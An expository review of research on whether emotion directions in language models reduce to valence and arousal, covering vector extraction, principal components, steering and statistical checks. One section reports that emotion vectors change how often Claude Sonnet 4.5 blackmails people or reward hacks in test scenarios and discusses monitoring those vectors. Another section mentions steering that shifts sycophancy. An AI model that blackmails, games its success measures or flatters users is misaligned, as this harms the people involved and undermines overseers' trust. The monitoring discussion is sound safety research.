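# Whether emotion representations in language models reduce to valence and arousal

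## What would it mean for emotion geometry to reduce to two dimensions?

A large language model learns from human writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Much of that writing is about people who are angry, ashamed, delighted or afraid, and what they do next depends on which of these they are. Representing the emotion internally therefore helps a model predict such text, and researchers can find these representations. For each emotion word, they can extract a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates passages expressing that emotion from other passages.

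Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted 171 emotion directions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the main axes of variation among these directions resemble valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), two scales long familiar in psychology. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, make a stronger claim about three smaller models, that a two-dimensional subspace organises their emotion vectors.

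A direction labelled "angry" may represent only a combination of valence and arousal, in this case quite unpleasant and quite activated. But "reduces to two dimensions" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. All of them concern how models represent emotion concepts, not whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state explicitly that their findings do not imply subjective experience.

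### How to compute an emotion vector

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. The running list is called the residual stream. At any layer, one can treat it as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions and ask which way it points when the text is angry.

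The usual recipe is a difference of means:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{x \in D_e}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here h(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer on text x, D_e is a set of texts expressing emotion e, and D_0 is a comparison set. Averaging cancels details specific to single texts, and subtraction removes what all the texts share, such as being English prose. This leaves the emotion vector, along with anything else the texts in D_e share that those in D_0 do not.

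Teams apply the recipe differently. Sun and colleagues used Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions, took h at the last token, and used neutral comments as D_0. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write the texts, twelve short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged h over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts to remove confounds.

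Changing the comparison set D_0 adds the same vector to every emotion vector, so the differences between emotions stay the same. But the angles between the emotion vectors change, and so does their cosine similarity, the most common measure of how similar two vectors are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

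Once researchers have a vector for each emotion, they usually apply principal component analysis. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to PC1 along which they vary most (PC2), and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, which is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. The components come without labels, so calling PC1 "valence" is an interpretation that needs support from human ratings.

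### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales between two opposites, and found that three dimensions, evaluation, potency and activity, summarised much of the variation. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches evaluation with the modern term valence, activity with arousal, and potency with dominance, the sense of having power or control rather than submitting to it. The paper explicitly does not claim that these three dimensions cover all psychological meaning.

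The best-known map of emotion, the circumplex, leaves out dominance. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) proposes a circle with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. An emotion's angle gives its mixture of pleasure and arousal, so excitement is equal parts of both, and depression is its opposite. Russell was arguing against the view, then standard among psychologists, that moods come as six to twelve independent factors such as sadness, anxiety and anger.

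He tested it on 28 emotion words in four ways. Thirty-six students sorted the words into the eight categories and arranged the categories around a circle. Another 34 grouped the words by similarity, and a scaling procedure mapped the words so that the distances between them fitted the groupings as closely as possible. The misfit fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three. Direct ratings of pleasure and arousal gave a third map, and each of the three maps accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others. Finally, 343 students rated how well each adjective described their feelings that day. Two principal components explained only 45.8% of the variance in those ratings, though some of the rest was measurement error.

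Angry and afraid sit close together on Russell's maps, both of them unpleasant and activated. But when Russell kept five components of the self-reports instead of two, angry and annoyed formed one component, while afraid joined alarmed and astonished in another. The three extra components explained only another 13.1% of the variance, and the five were not independent, because a further analysis reduced them to roughly the original plane. This supports two dimensions as a summary of the variance, but it does not show that anger and fear are the same.

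His other reason for stopping at two was conceptual. He thought further dimensions, such as dominance, described what precedes or follows an emotion rather than the emotion itself. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) later stated, "The number of dimensions required to describe affect is two." That claim is about affect, which this tradition distinguishes from emotion. As Sun and colleagues explain it, core affect is a continuous state of pleasantness and activation, and an emotion arises when someone attributes that state to a cause and gives it a culturally available label. On this account, we shouldn't expect two dimensions to distinguish fear from anger, because the difference lies in the attribution. An emotion vector comes from whole passages, including causes and consequences, so it may represent more than core affect.

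Psychologists also dispute how well the circle fits. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999) grants that the two-factor model captures robust properties of self-rated mood but concludes that the circumplex does not fit the data closely and that its dimensions are not entirely independent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) notes that more recent work often describes a V with neutral at the bottom, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be activated. A circle and a V both lie in a plane, so the choice between them does not change the number of dimensions.

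### The rating sets

Studies of language models use three collections of human ratings as benchmarks. In the oldest, from 1977, James Russell and Albert Mehrabian collected ratings of emotion terms on pleasure, arousal and dominance. In *Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance* (1996), Mehrabian reports that these three scales explained almost all the reliable variance in 42 questionnaire scales by other investigators. He puts anger at the controlling end of dominance and fear at the controlled end. Russell later described dominance's extra contribution in the 1977 study as small but significant.

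*Affective norms for English words (ANEW)* (Bradley and Lang, 1999) reports ratings of about a thousand words on nine-point scales for the same three dimensions. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) covers more than 20,000 words and uses best–worst scaling, in which annotators see a few words at a time and pick the highest and lowest on a given dimension. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extends the resulting lexicon, NRC-VAD, to more than 55,000 words and phrases. Choi and Weber checked their models against ANEW, and Sun and colleagues checked theirs against NRC-VAD.

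All three collections include dominance, which a comparison using only valence and arousal leaves out. The dimensions can also be correlated, as *Ousiometrics* (2021) points out for NRC-VAD. The strength of the correlation depends on what one samples. In Russell's data, pleasure and arousal correlated at .03 across the 28 words but at .36 across the students' reports of their own state. If valence correlates with another scale, subtracting everything that valence predicts also removes part of that scale.

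### Five emotions on three axes

"Reduces" can mean several things here. To distinguish them with an invented example, suppose a model represents each of five emotions with three numbers: valence, arousal, and control (also called dominance).

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| serene | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| angry | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| afraid | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| sad | −2 | −2 | 0 |

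Every column averages zero and no two columns correlate, so the three axes are also the three principal components. The squared entries add up to 30 for valence, 8 for arousal and 2 for control, or 75%, 20% and 5% of the variance.

The variance claim is that the valence–arousal subspace, the plane spanned by a valence direction and an arousal direction, holds most of the variance among emotion vectors. In the example it holds 95%, so the claim is true by any reasonable standard. For a real model, principal component analysis can refute the claim without any human ratings. No plane holds more variance than the one through PC1 and PC2, so if that plane holds little, the valence–arousal plane must also hold little. If the PC1–PC2 plane holds a lot, the claim could still be false, because that plane might represent something other than valence and arousal. Agreement between a two-dimensional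 map of the emotions and human ratings does not establish the claim either. Choi and Weber found such agreement at most layers of Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, although the variance was spread over many dimensions.

A mismatch between PC1 and valence does not count against the claim. Russell observed that rotating his axes by 45° gives excitement–depression and distress–contentment, which describe the same plane equally well.

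Variance shares also depend on the list of emotions. Adding two exact synonyms of "angry" and two of "afraid" to the table raises control's share from 5% to 11% without changing any emotion's position. Mehrabian similarly complained that factor analysis in personality research will produce achievement as a basic factor if it includes enough questions about achievement.

The decoding claim is that valence and arousal identify the emotion as accurately as the whole vector does. The example fails this test because angry and afraid both fall on (−2, 1) in the plane, so a guess between them is right only 50% of the time. Joyful, serene and sad each have their own position and can always be identified. Average accuracy across the five emotions is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5, or 80%, compared with 100% when all three numbers are known.

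So the variance claim can hold while the decoding claim fails. A dimension that explains more of the variance can even be worse at identifying the emotion. Valence explains 75% of the variance, but on its own it identifies the emotion only 40% of the time, because it only separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Control alone identifies the emotion 60% of the time, though it explains just 5% of the variance.

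The full vectors for angry and afraid have a cosine similarity of 0.67, which seems close. The similarity rises to 1 when control is removed, but falls to −1 when valence and arousal are removed instead. Evidence against the decoding claim would come from a test like the second removal, which removes the valence-arousal plane and checks whether a classifier can still distinguish two emotions with nearly equal valence and arousal on texts it has not seen. If the classifier fails for every such pair, the claim is not refuted.

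Two emotions almost never have exactly the same coordinates, so with perfect measurement the plane would separate nearly any list of emotions. In real data, individual texts scatter around each emotion's position, and separation depends on how large the gaps between emotions are relative to that scatter. Angry and afraid, for example, are 2 apart on control. If single texts are normally distributed around those positions with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of the control coordinate sorts about 84% of them correctly. With a standard deviation of 4, it sorts about 60% correctly, and the third axis is close to useless. The variance shares of the emotion vectors are the same in both cases because averaging has already removed the scatter.

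The causal claim is that an emotion vector affects a model's output only through its valence and arousal. Researchers test such claims by steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. The claim can be true of one behaviour and false of another, so it has to be made separately for each. Suppose, in the example, that the chance of the model sending someone a threat depends only on control. Steering with "angry" then raises that chance and steering with "afraid" lowers it, while steering along the valence and arousal axes has no effect, although those axes account for 95% of the variance. If the chance instead depends only on valence, the causal claim is true of threats, and "angry" and "afraid" have identical effects because they have the same valence.

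Two findings would refute the claim that emotion geometry reduces to valence and arousal. One is a pair of emotion vectors, matched on valence and arousal, that change a behaviour differently when added at equal strength. The other is an emotion vector that still produces its characteristic effect after its valence and arousal components are subtracted. Sun and colleagues shifted both refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by steering within one plane, which is good evidence that the plane matters but does not show that nothing else does. Steering in random directions outside the plane does not show this either, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a random direction will barely overlap with the one that separates anger from fear.

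### What a monitor would be reading

The question matters in practice because these vectors influence behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they affect how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmails someone in test scenarios and how often it reward hacks, meaning that it games the measure of success instead of doing the task. A developer might reasonably want to monitor the "desperate" and "angry" vectors while a model works, and have someone investigate when the activation of either one rises.

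If the reduction holds in the decoding sense, that monitor reports only valence and arousal. "Angry" and "afraid" both mean unpleasant and activated, and readings on 171 emotion words amount to two measurements. In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user cheerfully reports having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" vector rises, which is appropriate because the dose is dangerous. A monitor that measures only valence and arousal would have trouble telling this from hostility toward the user, so an alarm meant to catch hostility could also go off when someone was in danger.

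If the reduction fails, the labels carry information that valence and arousal alone would lose, so it is worth keeping a separate probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on activations) for each emotion that matters. Someone building a monitor therefore needs to know whether the decoding claim holds, and someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by steering needs to know whether the causal claim holds. The usual evidence, a plot of the first two principal components, bears directly only on the variance claim.

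## How clearly do valence and arousal appear in language models?

Valence appears clearly in models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta, and arousal appears less clearly. In the two models whose emotion vectors researchers have studied most closely, the first two components together account for only about 40% of the variance.

### The first two components in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200 stories for each of their 171 emotion vectors, or 205,200 stories in total. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so subtracting the mean across emotions removes most of the effect of topic.

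They took their main results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. There, PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. Their shares of the variance are 26% and 15% in the plot's caption but 27% and 14% on its axis labels, as Hollowell (2026) pointed out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Both pairs add up to 41%.

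To check the interpretation, Sofroniew and colleagues used the 45 emotions on their list that also have human ratings in the 1977 Russell and Mehrabian collection. Position on PC1 correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and position on PC2 with rated arousal at 0.66. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity predicts in the other, so pleasure ratings predict 66% of the variation along PC1 and arousal ratings 44% of the variation along PC2. Some of the remaining variation is due to error in the ratings, but "arousal" still fits PC2 less closely than "valence" fits PC1.

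Sofroniew and colleagues call these findings "not particularly surprising" and treat them as a sanity check on the vectors. They describe valence and arousal as global factors that structure the emotions, but they don't claim that the vectors reduce to these two dimensions. They say the vectors also encode "content specific to each cluster" of similar emotions.

### The same design in Gemma

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. He used the base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

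At layer 31 of 46, the first three principal components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. PC1 correlated with rated pleasure at 0.72 and PC2 with rated arousal at 0.67. Resampling the 45 rated emotions gave 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for pleasure and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's correlations fall inside both intervals, so 45 emotions are too few to show a difference between the models. PC1 had almost no correlation with arousal (−0.13), nor PC2 with pleasure (−0.02), so each component matches one scale rather than a mixture of both. Hollowell declined to count the arousal axis as replicated, because whether arousal falls on PC2 depends on the layer and the list of emotions.

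The agreement between Claude and Gemma is close, but Claude wrote the stories used for both models, so the shared geometry may partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) extended the comparison to six versions of Gemma 2. There are three sizes, each with a base model and a tuned model that Google trained further to follow instructions. The table also includes Claude for reference. "Left over" is the share of variance outside the first two components.

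| Model | PC1 | PC2 | Left over | PC1 with valence ratings | PC2 with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26–27% | 14–15% | 59% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 31.6% | 12.8% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 31.9% | 12.7% | 55% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 29.9% | 13.9% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29.2% | 13.6% | 57% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
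| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 13.4% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27.3% | 12.9% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The valence correlation barely changes with model size, while the arousal correlation ranges from 0.36 to 0.67. PC1's share falls by almost five percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. This drop is far larger than sampling error, since resampling the stories moves PC1's share by only about 0.1 points. Hollowell had predicted the opposite in a plan he registered before extracting vectors from the five new models. Size may not be the cause, though, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

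One way to summarise how widely variance is spread is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the components, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when one component holds all the variance and k when k components share it equally. For the invented five-emotion model, with shares of 75%, 20% and 5%, it is about 1.7. Among the base Gemma models, it rises from 6.9 at 2B to 8.4 at 27B. Another estimate, which uses only each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 4.3 dimensions at every size. The two estimates measure different things, and Hollowell computed no uncertainty for either, but both are well above two.

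A smaller PC1 apparently doesn't make emotions harder to tell apart. Hollowell gave each model stories that weren't used to compute its vectors, and assigned each story to the emotion with the nearest average. Between 2B and 27B, accuracy among the 171 emotions rose by 1.1 points in the base models and fell by 0.3 points in the tuned ones. This is a mild case of the share of variance on PC1 changing without much change in how accurately emotions can be identified.

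### Anger and fear in separate families

Components describe the whole set of vectors, while cosine similarity shows which emotions are near each other. In base Gemma 27B, Hollowell found that "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified". "Joyful" has a similarity of 0.977 with "happy", and "compassionate" has one of 0.965 with "empathetic".

Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the group with the nearest average, then updates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. One group held joy, excitement and elation, another held sadness and grief, and a third held anger, hostility and frustration. Hollowell's ten groups in Gemma were similar, with 29 emotions under "Fear and Overwhelm", 17 under "Hostile Anger" and 24 under "Exuberant Joy".

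The boundaries between groups are soft. K-means starts from random positions, and different starts give different groups. Hollowell measured the agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Across 50 random starts, Gemma's groupings agreed with each other at a mean of 0.686. They agreed with Claude's nearly as well, at 0.660 on average. Emotions such as "infatuated", "restless" and "bored" kept moving between groups, while the core emotions of each family stayed together. Among the anger words, 95% of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours were also in the anger family, compared with around 89% for the fear words.

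This matters because anger and fear are the standard example of two emotions that valence and arousal fail to separate. If the geometry were purely two-dimensional and gave them nearly the same coordinates, their neighbourhoods would mix, but Hollowell found separate families. These families do not prove that there is a third dimension, because the first two components may themselves separate anger from fear. In Gemma, "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" are at the unpleasant end of PC1, while "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" are at the activated end of PC2, although terror is surely as activated as indignation. Claude's components are similar, with fear and panic at the end of PC1 and anger and playfulness at the end of PC2. PC2 may therefore combine arousal with something that anger and playfulness share and fear lacks. If so, the first two components can separate anger from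 fear even where human ratings of valence and arousal would not.

The vectors also favour different words. Multiplying an emotion vector by a model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "angry" most strongly promotes tokens such as "anger", "rage" and "fury", and "afraid" promotes "panic" and "terror". Gemma gives similar lists. Two vectors that encoded only valence and arousal, with nearly equal values of each, would give every token nearly the same score. So the vectors differ in some other way that affects which words they promote, though this could be a difference between sets of words more than between emotions.

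### Maps built from Reddit comments

All these results come from stories that Claude wrote on request. Choi and Weber used comments that people wrote on Reddit, taken from the same labelled collection as Sun and colleagues' data. They asked each model to name the emotion in each comment and kept the comments it got right, only about one in five for Gemma-2-9B and one in seven for Mistral-7B.

Choi and Weber then built a map without computing emotion vectors. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two, so pairs that were easier to separate counted as farther apart. They used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into positions on a plane, then rotated and rescaled the plane to fit the valence and arousal ratings in ANEW as closely as possible. They checked whether the fit was better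 than when they shuffled the emotion labels.

The map fit better than shuffled labels at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, including all of Mistral's last 14. In the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, it did so at 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones. This is useful independent evidence because the texts, models and definition of distance were all different. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a map that placed emotions correctly by valence and almost randomly by arousal could still fit better than shuffled labels.

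Choi and Weber found the variance spread over many dimensions, with a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B. Much of this spread comes from their measure of distance, which was based on classifier accuracy. In Gemma the classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. Any 20 points at exactly equal distances from each other would have a participation ratio of 19, whatever emotions they represented. The figure of 17 therefore mainly reflects how often the classifiers succeeded. It is relevant to whether emotions can be told apart, but it is a poor estimate of how many dimensions organise them.

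Their maps show the V mentioned earlier, in which arousal rises as valence moves away from neutral in either direction. With this shape, valence helps predict arousal even if the linear correlation between them is zero. Hollowell found only a weak V in base Gemma 27B, where distance from the middle of PC1 correlated with position on PC2 at 0.24 across the 171 emotions.

The lists of emotions may explain some of the difference. The Reddit collection has no category for calm or contentment, which are pleasant but low in arousal and so would sit below the pleasant arm and blur the V. Sofroniew's list includes "calm" and "serene", so its map can be rounder. The curvature is modest in any case. Choi and Weber tried a method that measures distance along a curved surface, and it preserved neighbourhoods noticeably better than straight-line distances only when they reduced the map to one dimension.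 With two or more dimensions, straight-line distances did about as well.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, found valence and arousal in Chinese as well as English. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that are meant to be easier to interpret, on tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They projected the features of thousands of emotion-related words into three dimensions, all of which correlated with both valence and arousal. But the projection was guided by the emotion labels, so the three dimensions partly reflect those labels. With that many words, even weak correlations would be statistically significant. The result supports the presence of valence and arousal in both languages, but has little bearing on whether the models also represent other dimensions of emotion.

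### Valence before the first layer

Sofroniew and colleagues expected a much simpler system to show similar structure, and there was precedent for this in work on skip-gram models. A skip-gram model learns one vector for each word by predicting the words that appear nearby, and the vector stays the same whatever sentence the word is in. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, analysed such a model and concluded that it organises meaning primarily by affective distinctions, as Osgood had found for people. As Hollowell describes their results, the leading components included valence but not arousal.

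Large language models also start from fixed vectors, one for each token in the embedding table, which the layers then modify according to context. To test how much of the geometry exists before any layer has run, Hollowell took the same stories, averaged the token embeddings in each one, and computed emotion vectors in the usual way. This keeps the words in a story but discards their order and everything that depends on context.

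PC1 of these vectors correlated with rated valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. PC2 correlated with rated arousal at only 0.18, compared with 0.67. Hollowell also compared the cosine similarities between all pairs of emotions in the embeddings with those at layer 31, and the two sets matched at 0.88, where 1 means identical. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.960 in the embeddings.

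Much of the structure comes from the vocabulary. Stories about joy and stories about fear contain different words, and the embeddings of those words already differ in valence. A valence axis in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred how any character feels. Arousal seems to depend much more on what the layers compute. Hollowell found the same contrast in all six Gemma models. In the embedding table, valence correlations were 0.48 to 0.51, while arousal correlations were only 0.13 to 0.18 and not statistically significant in any of the models.

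These valence figures depend on the cleaning step, which removes the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. Without it, the correlation in the 2B and 9B embedding tables drops to between 0.03 and 0.07. The valence structure is still present in those models, but principal component analysis doesn't detect it because other differences between tokens are larger.

The embedding vectors have almost no arousal axis on PC2, so some of the 0.88 match must come from finer structure than valence, such as which emotions are near-synonyms. The words themselves may therefore also carry part of what distinguishes emotions beyond valence and arousal.

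### What the other 59% could be

In Claude, the first two components hold 41% of the variance, so the valence–arousal plane must leave out at least 59%. Read literally, the variance claim is therefore false of these vectors, because the plane doesn't hold most of the variance. Someone who believes in the reduction could reply that the claim is about emotions, and that the remaining variance might have little to do with them. It might consist of noise, leftover differences between stories, or effects of the word list. The percentage alone can't rule this out, nor can it settle the decoding and causal claims.

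A different word list would give different percentages from the same model. Sofroniew's 171 words include many near-synonyms. In Hollowell's grouping, 29 of them fall in the fear family and 17 in the anger family, against 8 in a family of compassionate emotions. As in the invented example, extra words for fear and anger increase the share of whatever separates fear from anger. The list also leans towards unpleasant emotions. In base Gemma 27B, 93 of the 171 emotions are on the negative half of PC1. Hollowell traced this to the list, since human valence ratings alone predict slightly more than 93 on that side.

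PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In base Gemma 27B, PC1 holds 43% of the variance at layer 10 and 27% at layer 31, while PC2's share stays roughly flat. A researcher who chose layer 10 would report that two components hold more than half the variance. But PC1 is a worse measure of valence around layer 10, despite its larger share. Its correlation with the valence ratings averages about 0.47 over the first twelve layers, compared with 0.72 at layer 31.

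Topic residue is harder to rule out. Giving every emotion the same topics removes each topic's average effect, but not the interactions between topics and emotions. A frightening story about a neighbour may involve an intruder, while an angry one may involve a dispute over noise. Details like these stay in the vectors if they recur across topics. Hollowell tried to show that the geometry is not specific to the stories by running the vectors over documents from other sources. Across all pairs of emotion vectors, cosine similarity correlated at 0.907 with how similarly the two vectors responded to tokens. This correlation is only limited support for the claim, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will respond alike to almost any text, emotional or not.

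Noise is the easiest of these explanations to check, and it does not fit Gemma. The first evidence against it is that PC3 in base Gemma 27B holds 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as PC2. If the 60% outside the plane were noise spread evenly over the remaining 168 components, each would hold about 0.4%. Noise need not be even, so this isn't conclusive, but the variances give no particular reason to stop at two components.

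A reliability estimate is a better test. Split each emotion's stories into two halves and compute a vector from each. Real structure will appear in both halves, while sampling noise will differ between them. If everything outside the plane were noise, the two vectors would agree only inside it, and their cosine similarity could hardly exceed 0.4. Hollowell made a comparison of this kind within each Gemma model and found median similarities of 0.944 to 0.956. Base Gemma 27B had the lowest, at 0.944. Suppose that the 40% inside its plane reproduced perfectly. The similarity c of the part outside then has to satisfy

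$$0.944 \approx 0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times c$$

which gives c of about 0.91. For a typical emotion, then, nearly all of what lies outside the plane comes back when one measures it again with other stories. Claude's vectors average over just as many stories per emotion, so their noise is probably small too.

That calculation infers the reliability of the leftover from an overall figure. A direct measurement would remove the plane from the vectors of both halves and compare what remains for each emotion. This would show whether the leftover of "angry" in one half matches the leftover of "angry" in the other half better than it matches that of "afraid", which an average over 171 emotions cannot show. Splitting the stories so that the halves share no topics would also deal with much of the topic residue.

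In a related test between models, Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation and rescaling that mapped one model's emotion vectors onto another's. He then used this mapping to predict the vectors for the remaining fifth, and checked whether each prediction was closest to the correct emotion out of 171. From base 2B to base 27B, all of the predictions were. With the first two components removed from both models, 96.5% still were. When he instead kept only two components of the source vectors, the correct emotion typically ranked 17th. With ten components, 74% of the predictions were correct, and with forty, 99% were.

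The structure outside the plane is therefore specific enough to identify individual emotions, and different models arrange it in much the same way. But both models were given the same stories, so incidental features of the stories could explain the similarity. Hollowell addressed this by giving each model a separate half of the topics. With the full vectors, 87 to 92% of the predictions were then correct. However, counting which words each story contained, without using a language model, did about as well on the same split, at 88%. Removing the names of the emotions from the count made no difference.

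## Is the arousal axis found in the model or fitted to it?

Researchers can look for arousal in emotion vectors using principal component analysis or regression. Principal component analysis uses no ratings, so if the second component tracks arousal, the axis comes from the vectors themselves. Regression finds the direction that best reproduces a set of arousal ratings, and it returns a direction even when the ratings are meaningless. Valence usually appears with either method, but arousal often appears only with regression, which can fit the ratings well by chance when there are few emotions.

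### Fitting two axes to 27 emotions

Sun and colleagues computed 27 emotion vectors at each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using only comments that annotators had given exactly one emotion label. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to +1, and averaged its answers to three differently worded prompts. Llama rated anger at −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

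Next they ran principal component analysis on the 27 vectors and kept the first k components, which gives every emotion k scores. Ridge regression then finds the weights β that best turn these scores into ratings:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\; \lVert \mathbf{Z}\boldsymbol\beta - \mathbf{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\boldsymbol\beta\rVert^2$$

Z is the 27 × k table of scores, and y holds the ratings minus their mean. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is the valence or arousal axis depending on which ratings y holds.

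The last step is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which subtracts from one axis its component along the other to make the two perpendicular. Because the method produces the right angle, the angle is not evidence that the model itself represents valence and arousal separately.

In Llama, the regression improved the correlation with human ratings less for valence than for arousal. PC1 alone correlated with the valence ratings at 0.89, and fitting several components raised this to 0.97. For arousal, the best single component reached only 0.54, while the fit reached 0.87. The fitted arousal correlations in the Qwen models were 0.79 and 0.81. Sun and colleagues conclude that arousal is distributed across secondary components.

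### What random ratings would achieve

To judge a fitted correlation of 0.87, one needs to know what the same fit would achieve on random numbers. Suppose first that λ is zero, which makes this ordinary least squares. After subtracting their mean, the 27 ratings form an arrow in a space of 26 dimensions. The regression projects that arrow onto the k dimensions that the scores span, and R² is the share of its squared length that remains. A random arrow has on average the same squared length along every dimension, so

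$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{k}{26}$$

With ten components this is 0.38, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. With all 26 components the fit is perfect, whatever the ratings are. The last two columns below give the probabilities that normally distributed random ratings would do as well as Llama's arousal fit and that they would reach 0.95.

| Components (k) | Expected R² | Equivalent r | Chance of r ≥ 0.87 | Chance of r ≥ 0.95 |
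|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.48 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 14 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 33% | 2% |
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 83% | 33% |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The meaning of 0.87 depends on k, and Sun and colleagues do not state k or λ. They also report no cross-validation, that is, fitting the axis on some emotions and predicting the ratings of the others. Their figures imply that k is at least three, because squared correlations with separate components add up, and if no single component's correlation exceeds 0.54 (0.54² = 0.29), it takes at least three to reach 0.87² = 0.76. A correlation of 0.87 is strong evidence of an arousal axis if k was three, but very little evidence if k was 18 or more. Choosing the best of Llama's 32 layers would further raise the correlation expected by chance.

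The ridge penalty lowers the chance level, because least squares gives the highest correlation with the ratings of any linear fit to the same scores. The penalty multiplies each component's contribution by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of the squared scores on that component. With λ = 1, a component with d² = 9 keeps 90% of its contribution, and one with d² = 1/9 keeps 10%. A heavy penalty therefore acts much like a smaller k. But if arousal is spread over secondary components, a penalty heavy enough to prevent overfitting would also shrink much of the arousal signal.

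Sun and colleagues repeated the fit with human ratings from NRC-VAD in place of the models' own. The arousal correlation rose to 0.95 in Llama, and to 0.83 and 0.87 in the Qwen models. The Llama result is harder to attribute to chance, since random ratings would seldom reach 0.95 with fewer than about 20 components. But the arousal axis fitted to human ratings was not quite the same as the one fitted to the models' ratings. The cosine similarity between them was above 0.65 at every layer, so they could be as much as 49° apart. For valence, the similarity was above 0.90 at every layer, so those axes could be at most 26° apart.

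Two much better tests would need no new data. One is to leave out one emotion at a time and predict its rating. The other is to shuffle the ratings a thousand times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer.

### Two words and a circle

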